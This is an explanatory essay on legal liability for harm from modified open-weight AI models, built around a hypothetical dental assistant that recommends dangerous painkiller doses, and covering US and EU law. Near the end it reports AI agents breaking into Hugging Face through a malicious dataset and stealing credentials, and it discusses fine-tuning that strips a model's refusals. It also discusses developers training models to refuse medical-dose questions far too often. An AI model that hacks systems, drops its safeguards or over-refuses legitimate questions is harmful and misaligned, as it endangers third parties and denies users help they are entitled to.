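B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a proper test of the assistant would have cost $45,000, as in the earlier example, and would have cut the yearly chance of a serious overdose among all the company's users from 20% to 2%. With a loss of $300,000, P × L is 0.18 × $300,000 = $54,000. This is more than the cost of the test, so the company should have run it. Juries rarely do this calculation, and lawyers would dispute every number. The patient might do better to point to a cheaper precaution, such as making the assistant refuse all questions about doses.

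The company could not avoid responsibility just by blaming the model it downloaded. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a driver was hurt when his car's wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, but New York's highest court held Buick responsible because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. A language model is harder to inspect than a wheel, but asking it about common painkillers is a simple test.

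The dental practice has a better excuse, since a small practice can reasonably rely on a specialist supplier for many things. The patient would answer that a health provider should not let software advise people on medicines without a dentist checking the advice. The patient's lawyers would probably sue the practice anyway, because dentists usually carry malpractice insurance.

### Proving which version caused the harm

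Suing the volunteers is harder. The first volunteer made a model more willing to answer health questions and offered it to the public, so a court might well find that harm to a patient was foreseeable. A clear warning against medical use would help that volunteer's defence. The second just compressed a file, which was careless only if a reasonable person would have checked whether compression made the answers worse.

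The patient also has to prove that a particular volunteer's change caused the overdose. Open weights have an advantage here, because experts can rerun the exact files if somebody has kept copies. With a closed service, the company may have changed or retired the model by the time of the trial. Suppose experts put the patient's question to each version 1,000 times and got these invented results:

| Version | Dangerous doses per 1,000 answers |
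|---|---|
| Developer's original model | 2 |
| After the first volunteer's fine-tuning | 30 |
| After the second volunteer's compression | 90 |

US civil courts normally ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. Compression meets that standard because it added 60 of the 90 dangerous answers (67%). Fine-tuning added 28 (31%) and the original model accounts for the other 2 (about 2%), so neither meets it.

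That calculation treats the changes as independent, which they may not be. Compressing the original model might have done no damage. In that case the dangerous answers came from the combination, and a court could treat both changes as causes. The company's instructions to the assistant could also have contributed. Still, these figures would be good evidence for the developer, whose version almost never made the mistake.

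### When a later actor breaks the chain

The developer would also argue that other people's conduct came between the model's release and the injury. US law calls such conduct a superseding cause if it relieves the earlier party of liability, which generally requires the conduct to have been unforeseeable or extraordinary. Someone else's ordinary, predictable mistake does not usually qualify.

A developer that invites everyone to modify its model can hardly call fine-tuning extraordinary, and people routinely fine-tune models for medical use. A court could therefore reject the argument that fine-tuning broke the chain of causation. It could still dismiss the claim, because the patient has to show that the developer itself was careless. The developer published a general-purpose model with a warning that its answers may be wrong, and it could not have tested a derivative that did not yet exist.

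The claim would be stronger if the developer had promoted the model for medical advice, or had found in its own tests that light fine-tuning made the model dangerous on medical questions and warned no one. A developer might worry that such tests would create evidence against it, but not testing could also look careless.

### If the last actor is a criminal

Suppose instead that an extortionist breaks into the software company's system and changes the assistant's instructions so that it recommends double doses. Courts are more willing to find that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation than that a careless mistake does. They make an exception if the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. A landlord who leaves a building's front door unlocked for months may have to compensate a tenant whom an intruder attacks. By the same reasoning, the company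 might have to pay if it left the assistant's settings without a password.

The exception could also apply to a developer that releases a model with dangerous hacking abilities. If a criminal used GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital and a patient died, the family could argue that the release was careless precisely because criminals might misuse the model. Z.ai would struggle to deny that it foresaw this danger, because it had publicly delayed releasing the weights over the model's hacking ability.

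But the family would have to prove that the attacker used GLM-5.3 and that the attack would have failed without it. Investigators can rarely prove the first. If another available model would have worked as well, the release may not have caused the death in the legal sense. Courts are also reluctant to make one party responsible for controlling strangers. The family could reply that it is suing over Z.ai's own decision to publish the model, but no court seems to have ruled on such a claim.

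Criminal law is an even less reliable way to hold the developer responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws in cases involving AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He thought existing injury law was flexible enough to help, but also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

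### Is a model a product?

Under strict product liability, a business must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The patient would no longer have to prove that the software company should have tested the doses. However, US courts developed the rule for physical goods such as cars and power tools, and they disagree about how far it extends to software.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was not strictly liable to two people who relied on the book, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. It reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might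 also be a product.

The software company would compare its assistant to the mushroom book, since incorrect information hurt the patient, while the patient would compare it to a chart. An assistant that people consult about a specific medicine seems closer to a tool, but its replies are still words, and courts are wary of awarding damages for words.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* favours people seeking compensation for harm. The mother of a teenager who killed himself after using a chatbot brought the case. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her pursue Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties settled in early 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Character.AI was also a closed service, so the decision does not settle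 whether a downloadable file of weights is itself a product.

Even if it is, the developer has further defences. Under a widely used American rule, the supplier of a component is liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product. A developer that has never heard of the dental software company took no part in building the assistant, so the patient would have to show that the original weights were defective. In the invented test, those weights gave only two dangerous answers in a thousand. Strict liability also generally applies only to businesses, so hobbyists who share models for free would not face it.

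### Can the patient sue the host?

Hugging Face would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. People usually can't sue a social network over a user's post, for example, although they can sue a newspaper over a letter it prints. Hugging Face could argue that weights uploaded by a volunteer are also information that somebody else provided.

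The patient would argue that the claim concerns a defective product rather than a publication. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), after a replacement laptop battery from a third-party seller exploded and burned the buyer. But Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it, whereas Hugging Face hosted a free file and never dealt with the patient. The claim would therefore be weak even without Section 230.

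A host that runs the model, however, would be unwise to count on immunity for the replies it generates. If the software company had used Hugging Face's servers to generate the assistant's replies, the volunteer would have provided the weights but not the sentence about painkillers. Section 230 does not protect a service from claims over information that it helped to create. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces, though courts can read it differently.

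### California's AB 316

A defendant might also try to blame the model. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has prevented anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) describes the concern behind the law, which is that AI systems can act in ways developers and deployers did not foresee, and courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame.

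AB 316 covers every actor in the dental example who worked on the model or used it, with no exception for open weights or for people who earn nothing. But it removes only one defense, so defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. In a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters describe the bill as clarifying what even its opponents agreed the law should be. If so, it changes little in the dental case, where the dispute is about which people are to blame.

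That dispute can cost the patient money. On a negligence claim in California, each defendant who is at fault can have to pay all of the victim's financial losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a jury found the company 60% at fault, the first volunteer 25% and the second 15%:

| | Total award | Owed by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills and lost wages | $100,000 | $100,000 |
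| Pain and lasting damage | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $220,000 |

If nobody can find the volunteers, the patient loses $80,000. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to blame anonymous people, and AB 316 specifically lets them present evidence of other people's fault. The company would owe the full $300,000 under strict product liability, which is one reason it matters whether software is a product.

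### Federal bills

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Experts warned that existing US law might not cover AI agents that act in ways nobody intended.

Several bills try to settle who would pay. The most relevant to the dental case is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and make their developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises. Developers would also be liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, no matter how careful they had been.

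The bill has no exemption for open-source models, but it protects a developer from strict liability if a "substantial modification" was the only cause of the harm. The definition excludes changes that the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated. A developer that publishes weights under a licence permitting modification has arguably authorised the volunteer's fine-tuning, so it might lose the protection even if the fine-tuning alone caused the harm. It could still argue that its original model was not defective.

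Under another provision, if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise beyond reach, the patient could make a deployer pay whatever the developer would have owed. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, which would include both the software company and the practice. Either could then seek the money from the developer, but the provision applies only when the developer is out of reach. A dental practice that chose a free Chinese model, or bought a product that contained one, could end up paying for a mistake in how the developer trained it.

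The bill would also require foreign developers to name a US resident to receive legal papers before they could offer an AI system in the United States. This would make it easier to sue Z.ai, for example, though not necessarily to collect damages from it.

Other proposals focus on AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). When Hawley announced it, he described liability for reckless design and reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. Recklessness is usually harder to prove than carelessness. The bill would not help the dental patient, whose case involved no hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents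 cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

A bipartisan House draft bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law would probably still apply, because it does not target AI. AB 316 is less certain, because it mentions developers but also covers people who only use AI.

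Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who take control of both chambers that month, are preparing legislation on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Europe's new product liability rules

Now suppose the practice is in Spain and the software company launches its assistant in 2027. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The developer counts as a manufacturer and must pay for injuries caused by defects even if it was not careless. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product.

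A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe, so a line under the chat window advising patients to consult a dentist would not shield the company from liability. The patient could recover for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company that loses its business files in a ransomware attack cannot.

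The company can still borrow one argument from the mushroom case, that its advice is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper told readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours when it meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But the argument will probably fail here, because the dental assistant is software that produces advice for a particular patient, and the directive names AI systems.

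### Who pays for free software in a commercial product

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, a company that builds such software into a product is liable for defects in that software, but the person who gave it away is not.

| Party in the dental example | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
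| Software company | Liable for the whole assistant, including the parts it downloaded |
| Two volunteers | Not liable if they shared the files as a hobby |
| Developer that publishes weights as part of its business | May be liable, but only if its model was defective and contributed to the harm |
| University or charity that publishes weights | Usually not liable |
| Hugging Face | Usually not liable for storing files; may be liable if it supplies a product itself |
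| Dental practice | Not covered for using the product; national law on negligence and contracts applies |

A free model does not automatically qualify for the exclusion. As under the AI Act, a company that gives away a model to attract customers is probably acting commercially. The licence must also let anyone run, study, change and share the software. Many open-weight models have restrictive licences or come without their training code, so a court could decide that they are not open-source. That would make little difference to a hobbyist, because someone acting outside business does not put a product on the market.

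If the developer was acting commercially, the patient could claim against it as the manufacturer of a component. The developer could defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after it published the model. The hypothetical figures of two dangerous answers before the changes and 90 afterwards would support that defence.

But the directive removes that defence for a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. It defines control to include changes by other people that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". An MIT licence expressly allows anyone to modify the model. The patient's lawyer could therefore argue that the volunteer's fine-tuning was within the developer's control, even though the developer had never heard of the volunteer.

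That would be a startling result, and lawmakers were probably thinking of cases such as a television maker arranging for another company to supply an app. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to somebody adding a component just by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. But an open licence does more than fail to forbid something, so the courts will have to decide what the wording covers.

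A business that fine-tunes models would be more exposed to liability than the volunteers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the new version. Unless other product safety rules set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Turning a general chatbot into a medical one could meet that test even if it took very little training. The AI Act's one-third threshold for modifiers depends on computing power, so the business could have no duties under that Act as a model provider and still have to compensate a patient harmed by the chatbot.

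### Easier proof in Europe

The patient still has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the reply and the hospital's records, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, including its test results and logs.

If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the assistant did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

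If the evidence is too technical for an ordinary person to prove the case even after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under the preamble, people suing over an AI system should not have to explain how it works. A company can try to disprove any of these presumptions, and is much more likely to succeed if it has good test records. These rules give deployers a reason to keep logs, which small firms often neglect to do.

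Under the directive, if a security weakness made the assistant defective and an extortionist exploited it, the company can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the extortionist. A US court would first ask whether the extortionist's crime broke the chain of causation between the defect and the patient's harm.

The directive will be less useful at first because it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so the older rules, which do not mention software, probably still apply to the original release. The Spanish patient can still rely on the new rules against the software company because the assistant is a new product, even if it contains an old model.

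A directive also works through national law, and member states have until 9 December to adopt theirs. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but it has no effect until parliament passes it. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. The patient generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover claims outside the product rules. The directive would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that a careless provider or user caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who wants to sue the dental practice for careless use of the assistant therefore depends on Spanish negligence law, and someone who loses a job because of a biased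 model must rely on discrimination or data protection law.

### What courts have decided about downloadable models

No court seems to have ordered the developer of a downloadable model to compensate someone injured by a modified version of it. The closest rulings concern copyright. They bear on whether a developer is legally responsible for the copies people download, but they do not settle who pays for harm such as a wrong dose.

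In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued the company behind Stable Diffusion in England. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence of training in the UK. The remaining copyright issue was whether importing and distributing the model there was unlawful (Adde, 2026). English law bans dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy, a rule that most obviously fits things like pirated books and discs.

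On 4 November 2025, the High Court ruled in Getty's case against Stability AI that an "article" in copyright law need not be a physical object. But it found that Stability's model weights were not an infringing copy, because they contained patterns learned from Getty's pictures and did not store the pictures (Simkins, *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*, 2025). Getty won only a limited trade mark claim.

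Stability won on copyright, but under the ruling a foreign developer could still in principle be liable for making a model available in the UK if somebody proved that the model stored copies of protected images, according to Mondaq. Publishing weights instead of shipping a disc would not be a defence. The judge allowed Getty to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

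Other courts have been more willing to find copies inside a model. A week after the Getty ruling, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. In August 2024, a US judge let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work, without yet deciding whether it does. If the view that models can contain copies prevails, each download of such a model could be an unlawful copy, and the developer might be liable for the downloads however people used the file.

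The English decision helps an injured patient less, because it interprets the word "article" in a copyright statute and Britain's product liability law uses different words. Britain has also left the EU, so a patient at a practice in Leeds could not use the new directive.

### Collecting the money

A patient with a good case may still find nobody who can pay. The volunteers are the hardest to reach. An American court can order Hugging Face to reveal an account's email address and connection records, but this information may lead only to a throwaway address. Even if the patient identifies the first volunteer, that person may be a student with no savings, and the lawsuit could cost more than the patient would recover.

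A foreign developer is hard to sue in the United States, even when it is easy to identify. A US court can hear a case only if the defendant has a sufficient connection to the state where the court sits. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's machine cut off four of a worker's fingers in New Jersey, but the Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company there because it had not targeted that state. A Chinese developer that uploads a free model for the whole world could make a similar argument. Even if a patient harmed by the model won, the developer might have no property in the United States, and the patient would then have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

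The EU directive partly solves this by letting the patient sue an importer or the foreign manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This may not work for open-weight models, because the AI Act exempts many open-source developers from appointing one. The software company may then be the only business in Europe that the patient can sue.

The MIT and Apache licences disclaim both warranties and liability, but this affects the company more than the patient, who never agreed to the terms. In the EU, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive. The company accepted the licence when it used the model, so if it pays the patient and then tries to recover part of the money from the developer or a volunteer, the disclaimer may defeat its claim. National laws differ on how far a business can exclude its own liability.

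The loss will therefore often stay with the software company, which may not have the money, since a $300,000 award is more than half its annual sales. If it has insurance that covers the assistant, the insurer pays. Otherwise the company may go bankrupt, and the patient has to share whatever remains with its other creditors, including its landlord, bank and staff.

The directive allows, but does not require, European countries to create compensation funds for victims whose product claims fail because a company is insolvent or nobody is liable. In the United States, the patient would probably seek compensation from the practice and its malpractice insurer. The patient would have to show that the practice was careless to trust the assistant, or persuade the practice to settle before a jury decides.

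## Who ought to answer for the harm?

In the dental example, the law would mostly leave the loss with the small software company, which is the easiest party to find and sue but may not be the one that ought to bear it. Some people would hold whoever controls how a model is used responsible, while others would put more of the responsibility on the developer or divide it among the parties in the chain.

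### Responsibility follows control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert points out that a model only produces outputs. Other people decide what data it can read, which tools it can use and whether somebody has to approve its actions. For example, a model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the product around the model allows it. Buytaert argues that whoever set those permissions had a late chance to prevent the harm and should answer for not taking it.

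He compares this with Drupal, his own open-source project. If someone builds a fraudulent website with Drupal, the site's owner is responsible. The project answers for what it controls, such as fixing security flaws and telling site owners to upgrade.

In the dental case, this puts most of the responsibility on the software company, which let its assistant answer questions about doses. This is useful in practice because a company that can't shift the blame to upstream developers has a good reason to check what it sells.

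But publishing the weights is also a decision, and only the developer controls it. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that open release irreversibly gives the world everything a model can do, including anything malicious fine-tuning can bring out. A developer knows that somebody will probably strip out the refusals, because people routinely do. Ramakrishnan therefore rejects as indefensible the view that developers should never be liable for misuse they could foresee. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has defended a similar view, arguing that only specific applications should create liability.

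Buytaert accepts much of this objection. He holds developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, and he says the strongest argument for restrictions is that a release cannot be undone. But he would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make a catastrophe much easier to cause, compared with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move access to another country. By catastrophe he means mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary product failures. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, though he expected one to.

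This test is for deciding whether to ban a model, so it can't settle who should pay for a wrong dose. A developer could pass it easily and still have been careless, for instance by hiding its own finding that light fine-tuning made the model unreliable about medicines. Buytaert gives developers a duty to test but doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

His principle also works badly for people who have control but can't use it well, such as the staff of the dental practice.

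### The case for putting more on the developer

Around 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this into a test for courts. A judge applying Learned Hand's formula has to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, while a judge applying the 1972 test only has to decide who was in the best position to make that judgment and act on it. That party pays, whether or not it was careless.

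The company that built an AI model is often the party best placed to prevent harm, according to the think tank LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). Regulators don't yet know which precautions to require, but a company facing liability can look for the cheapest ones itself. A developer can also take one precaution before release that protects everyone, whereas after release thousands of people would each have to take their own.

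However, the cheapest cost avoider isn't always the developer. The costs in this table are invented:

| Harm | Precaution by the developer | Precaution downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to attack hospitals | Delay the release while software makers fix the flaws it can find: $5 million | 5,000 hospitals each buy $50,000 of extra protection: $250 million |
| The dental assistant recommends a dangerous dose | Test the model for every medical product somebody might build: $10 million | The software company blocks questions about doses: $1,000 |

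Even the $10 million test would miss any fault the two volunteers introduced later. Calabresi's principle is therefore a much stronger reason to hold the developer responsible for hacking than for the overdose.

The argument is also stronger when the victim never chose to use the model. Unhappy users can put some pressure on companies to be careful by switching to a competitor, but LawAI points out that third parties have no such leverage. For example, if criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient whose operation is cancelled as a result has no business to withdraw from the model's developer.

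### When the responsible party has no money

Making small companies and volunteers liable may not make them careful, because they can't lose more than they own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects parties that are "judgment proof", meaning they can't fully pay what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability the same as one that causes $30,000.

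Suppose a company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does L of damage. Society's total expected cost is:

x + p(x) × L

If the company's assets, y, are smaller than L, and it has no insurance and is liable for every accident, its own expected cost is only:

x + p(x) × y

The company chooses the x that minimises the second sum, so it spends too little. In the earlier dental example, a $45,000 test was worth buying because it cut the yearly chance of a $300,000 overdose from 20% to 2%. Whether the company would buy it depends on what the company has to lose:

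| Company's assets | Expected saving if it pays for every accident | Expected saving if it pays only when careless | Does it buy the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 | No |
| $240,000 | $43,200 | $48,000 | Only under the carelessness rule |
| $300,000 | $54,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

The carelessness rule works slightly better because a company that runs the test owes nothing for accidents that still happen. This is a general result in Shavell's model. But neither rule gives a company with $100,000 enough reason to run the test, and the threat of liability would hardly affect a volunteer with $2,000 in savings.

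Insurance doesn't automatically solve the problem. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium covers damage they would never have paid for, so they may reasonably choose not to buy insurance. A government can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this can keep people with little money out of worthwhile activities. Hobbyists who share models are an obvious group that such a rule could exclude.

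A developer worth billions of dollars can pay a $300,000 award and has reason to avoid a thousand of them. But large companies can be judgment proof too. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An AI developer might be in the same position if its model helped someone shut down a country's hospitals. So the argument for developer liability is stronger for ordinary injuries than for disasters.

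### What developers can't foresee or price

Ramakrishnan opposes making developers pay for all misuse regardless of fault. In one of his examples, a university gets a model's weights from a developer and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets a wrong diagnosis as a result, the university may properly be liable, but the developer had no reason to expect the mistake. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that a developer can't anticipate them all, and an insurer would struggle to set a premium.

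Open weights make the risk of accidents especially difficult to price. A company that sells access to a closed model can include the expected cost of accidents in its price and charge risky customers more. A developer that gives its weights away charges nothing and usually doesn't know who downloads them. LawAI suggests letting companies divide liability among themselves by contract, but the developer in the dental example never dealt with the software company.

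Liability without fault could also make models less useful. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to refuse far too often. The people who would have benefited from a good answer don't pay the developer for it, so the developer doesn't bear their loss when the model refuses.

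Supporters of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise useful AI to make up for this. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave developers with the same reason to refuse risky questions. The subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answers, and it is hard to imagine a government doing that well.

Ramakrishnan prefers to make developers pay only when they have been careless. He would let a jury infer carelessness if a model malfunctions badly, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. This solves most of the problem of foresight, but a careful developer owes the victim nothing, so the victim may still have nobody to collect from. Ramakrishnan also worries that the fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. That is a good reason not to rely on liability alone, and he considers regulation before release urgent.

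### Volunteers and academics

A graduate student who shares a small model earns nothing from it and can't afford a lawyer. If the student could be sued over a product a stranger built with the model, the safe choice would be not to publish. Society would lose some useful research, and large companies would have fewer rivals.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that generosity is a poor reason for immunity. Courts once protected charities from lawsuits, but that idea has fallen out of favour. Under ordinary injury law, people who give things away must also take reasonable care. In *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), he compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under traditional judge-made law, giving food away rather than selling it did not change the donor's liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection.

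The same compromise could work for models. A law might protect the second volunteer, who compressed a file in good faith, but not someone who gives away a model built to generate nude images of real people. The same protection would make little sense for a company such as Z.ai, which publishes weights as part of its business.

Estimates of how many volunteers would stop publishing are mostly guesswork. Fear of a lawsuit can deter even people who would probably win, so a clear exemption may matter more to volunteers than a lenient standard of care.

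### Sharing responsibility along the chain

Buytaert's own proposal would partly share responsibility. He compares AI with driving, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers have to pass a test and bars can lose their licences. In many American states, a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. For AI, he would make developers answer for testing and release, hosts for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. One weakness of the comparison is that a bartender can see the customer, but a developer never sees the person who downloads its model.

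Sharing responsibility makes sense because no single party could prevent every kind of harm, but it can bring back the problem of many hands. Suppose three companies each check a model, and each independently catches 80% of dangerous faults. Only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of faults get past all three. If each company relaxes because it is counting on the other two, and catches only 40%, then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% get through, slightly more than the 20% that one careful company would miss alone. These figures are invented, but the risk is realistic. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found that the division of safety work between developers and users of open models was unclear and had no established norms.

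The best reply is to give each party a different job. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers disclose which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to others, so that a company choosing a model knows what remains to be done. In the dental case, the developer might have to report how fine-tuning affects its safeguards, while the software company would have to test doses, and neither could use the other's work as an excuse for neglecting its own.

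The patient also needs one party that has to pay in full and can then recover money from the others. Otherwise the patient has to work out what each party in the chain did. The obvious candidate is the company that sold the product, provided it has insurance. This is hard on a small business that made only one of several mistakes, but leaving a blameless patient to trace the fault would be worse.

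### Openness as a source of accountability

Openness can make it harder to tell who is responsible for harm, but its supporters argue that it also makes powerful companies easier to hold to account. Anyone can examine a published model, whereas outsiders can test a closed one only as far as its owner allows. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say, while people with an open model's weights can choose differently. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on an open model years later, which is impossible with a closed model once the company has retired it.

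Kapoor and colleagues describe limits to most of these benefits. Some research needs the training data, which developers seldom publish. Companies may have more choice of models but still depend on a few chipmakers. Someone also has to scrutinize the models, and a researcher who finds a fault can rarely do more than damage the developer's reputation.

In July 2026 companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter supporting open weights. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The programmer Simon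 Willison read the letter as an attempt to head off US restrictions on open models (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

Many signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that companies need to run their own models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, Hugging Face hosts models, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in companies that build on them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined later although they mostly sell closed models, so commercial interest doesn't explain every signature equally well.

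Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. Buytaert reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

The letter asks the government to provide computing power, shared data and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. It doesn't propose who should compensate people harmed by an open model. Its signatories make a good case that openness has public benefits, but those benefits don't justify leaving the victims uncompensated.

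### How much harm does a release add?

The case for openness is stronger if a release adds little to existing dangers. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing this marginal risk. An assessor first describes the threat, then the risk without open models and the defences already in place. The assessor next looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states what remains uncertain.

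People made fake nude pictures with Photoshop long before AI, but that took skill. Once somebody has fine-tuned an open model to produce images of a particular person, almost anyone can make more. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable, and later evidence supports them. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of various kinds of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. This meant people were often arguing from different assumptions, though it didn't prove the studies wrong.

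In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no successful criminal use of open models for this purpose, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Both points look much weaker after GLM-5.3. In August 2026, Axios reported that the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, though such agents can also run on closed models.

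Marginal risk can also make a series of releases look harmless. Suppose each of ten releases raises the yearly losses from cybercrime by 5% compared with the release before. No single developer has added much, but losses end up 63% higher. Each developer can also say that a rival's model was already available, the excuse Thompson rejected. Marginal risk helps a government decide whether blocking one release would do any good, but it is less useful for deciding whether the developer acted responsibly.

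### Closed models leave a different gap

Both sides can cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Some closed models refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands. By running GLM-5.2 on their own servers, the staff did in hours what would usually take days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to another company.

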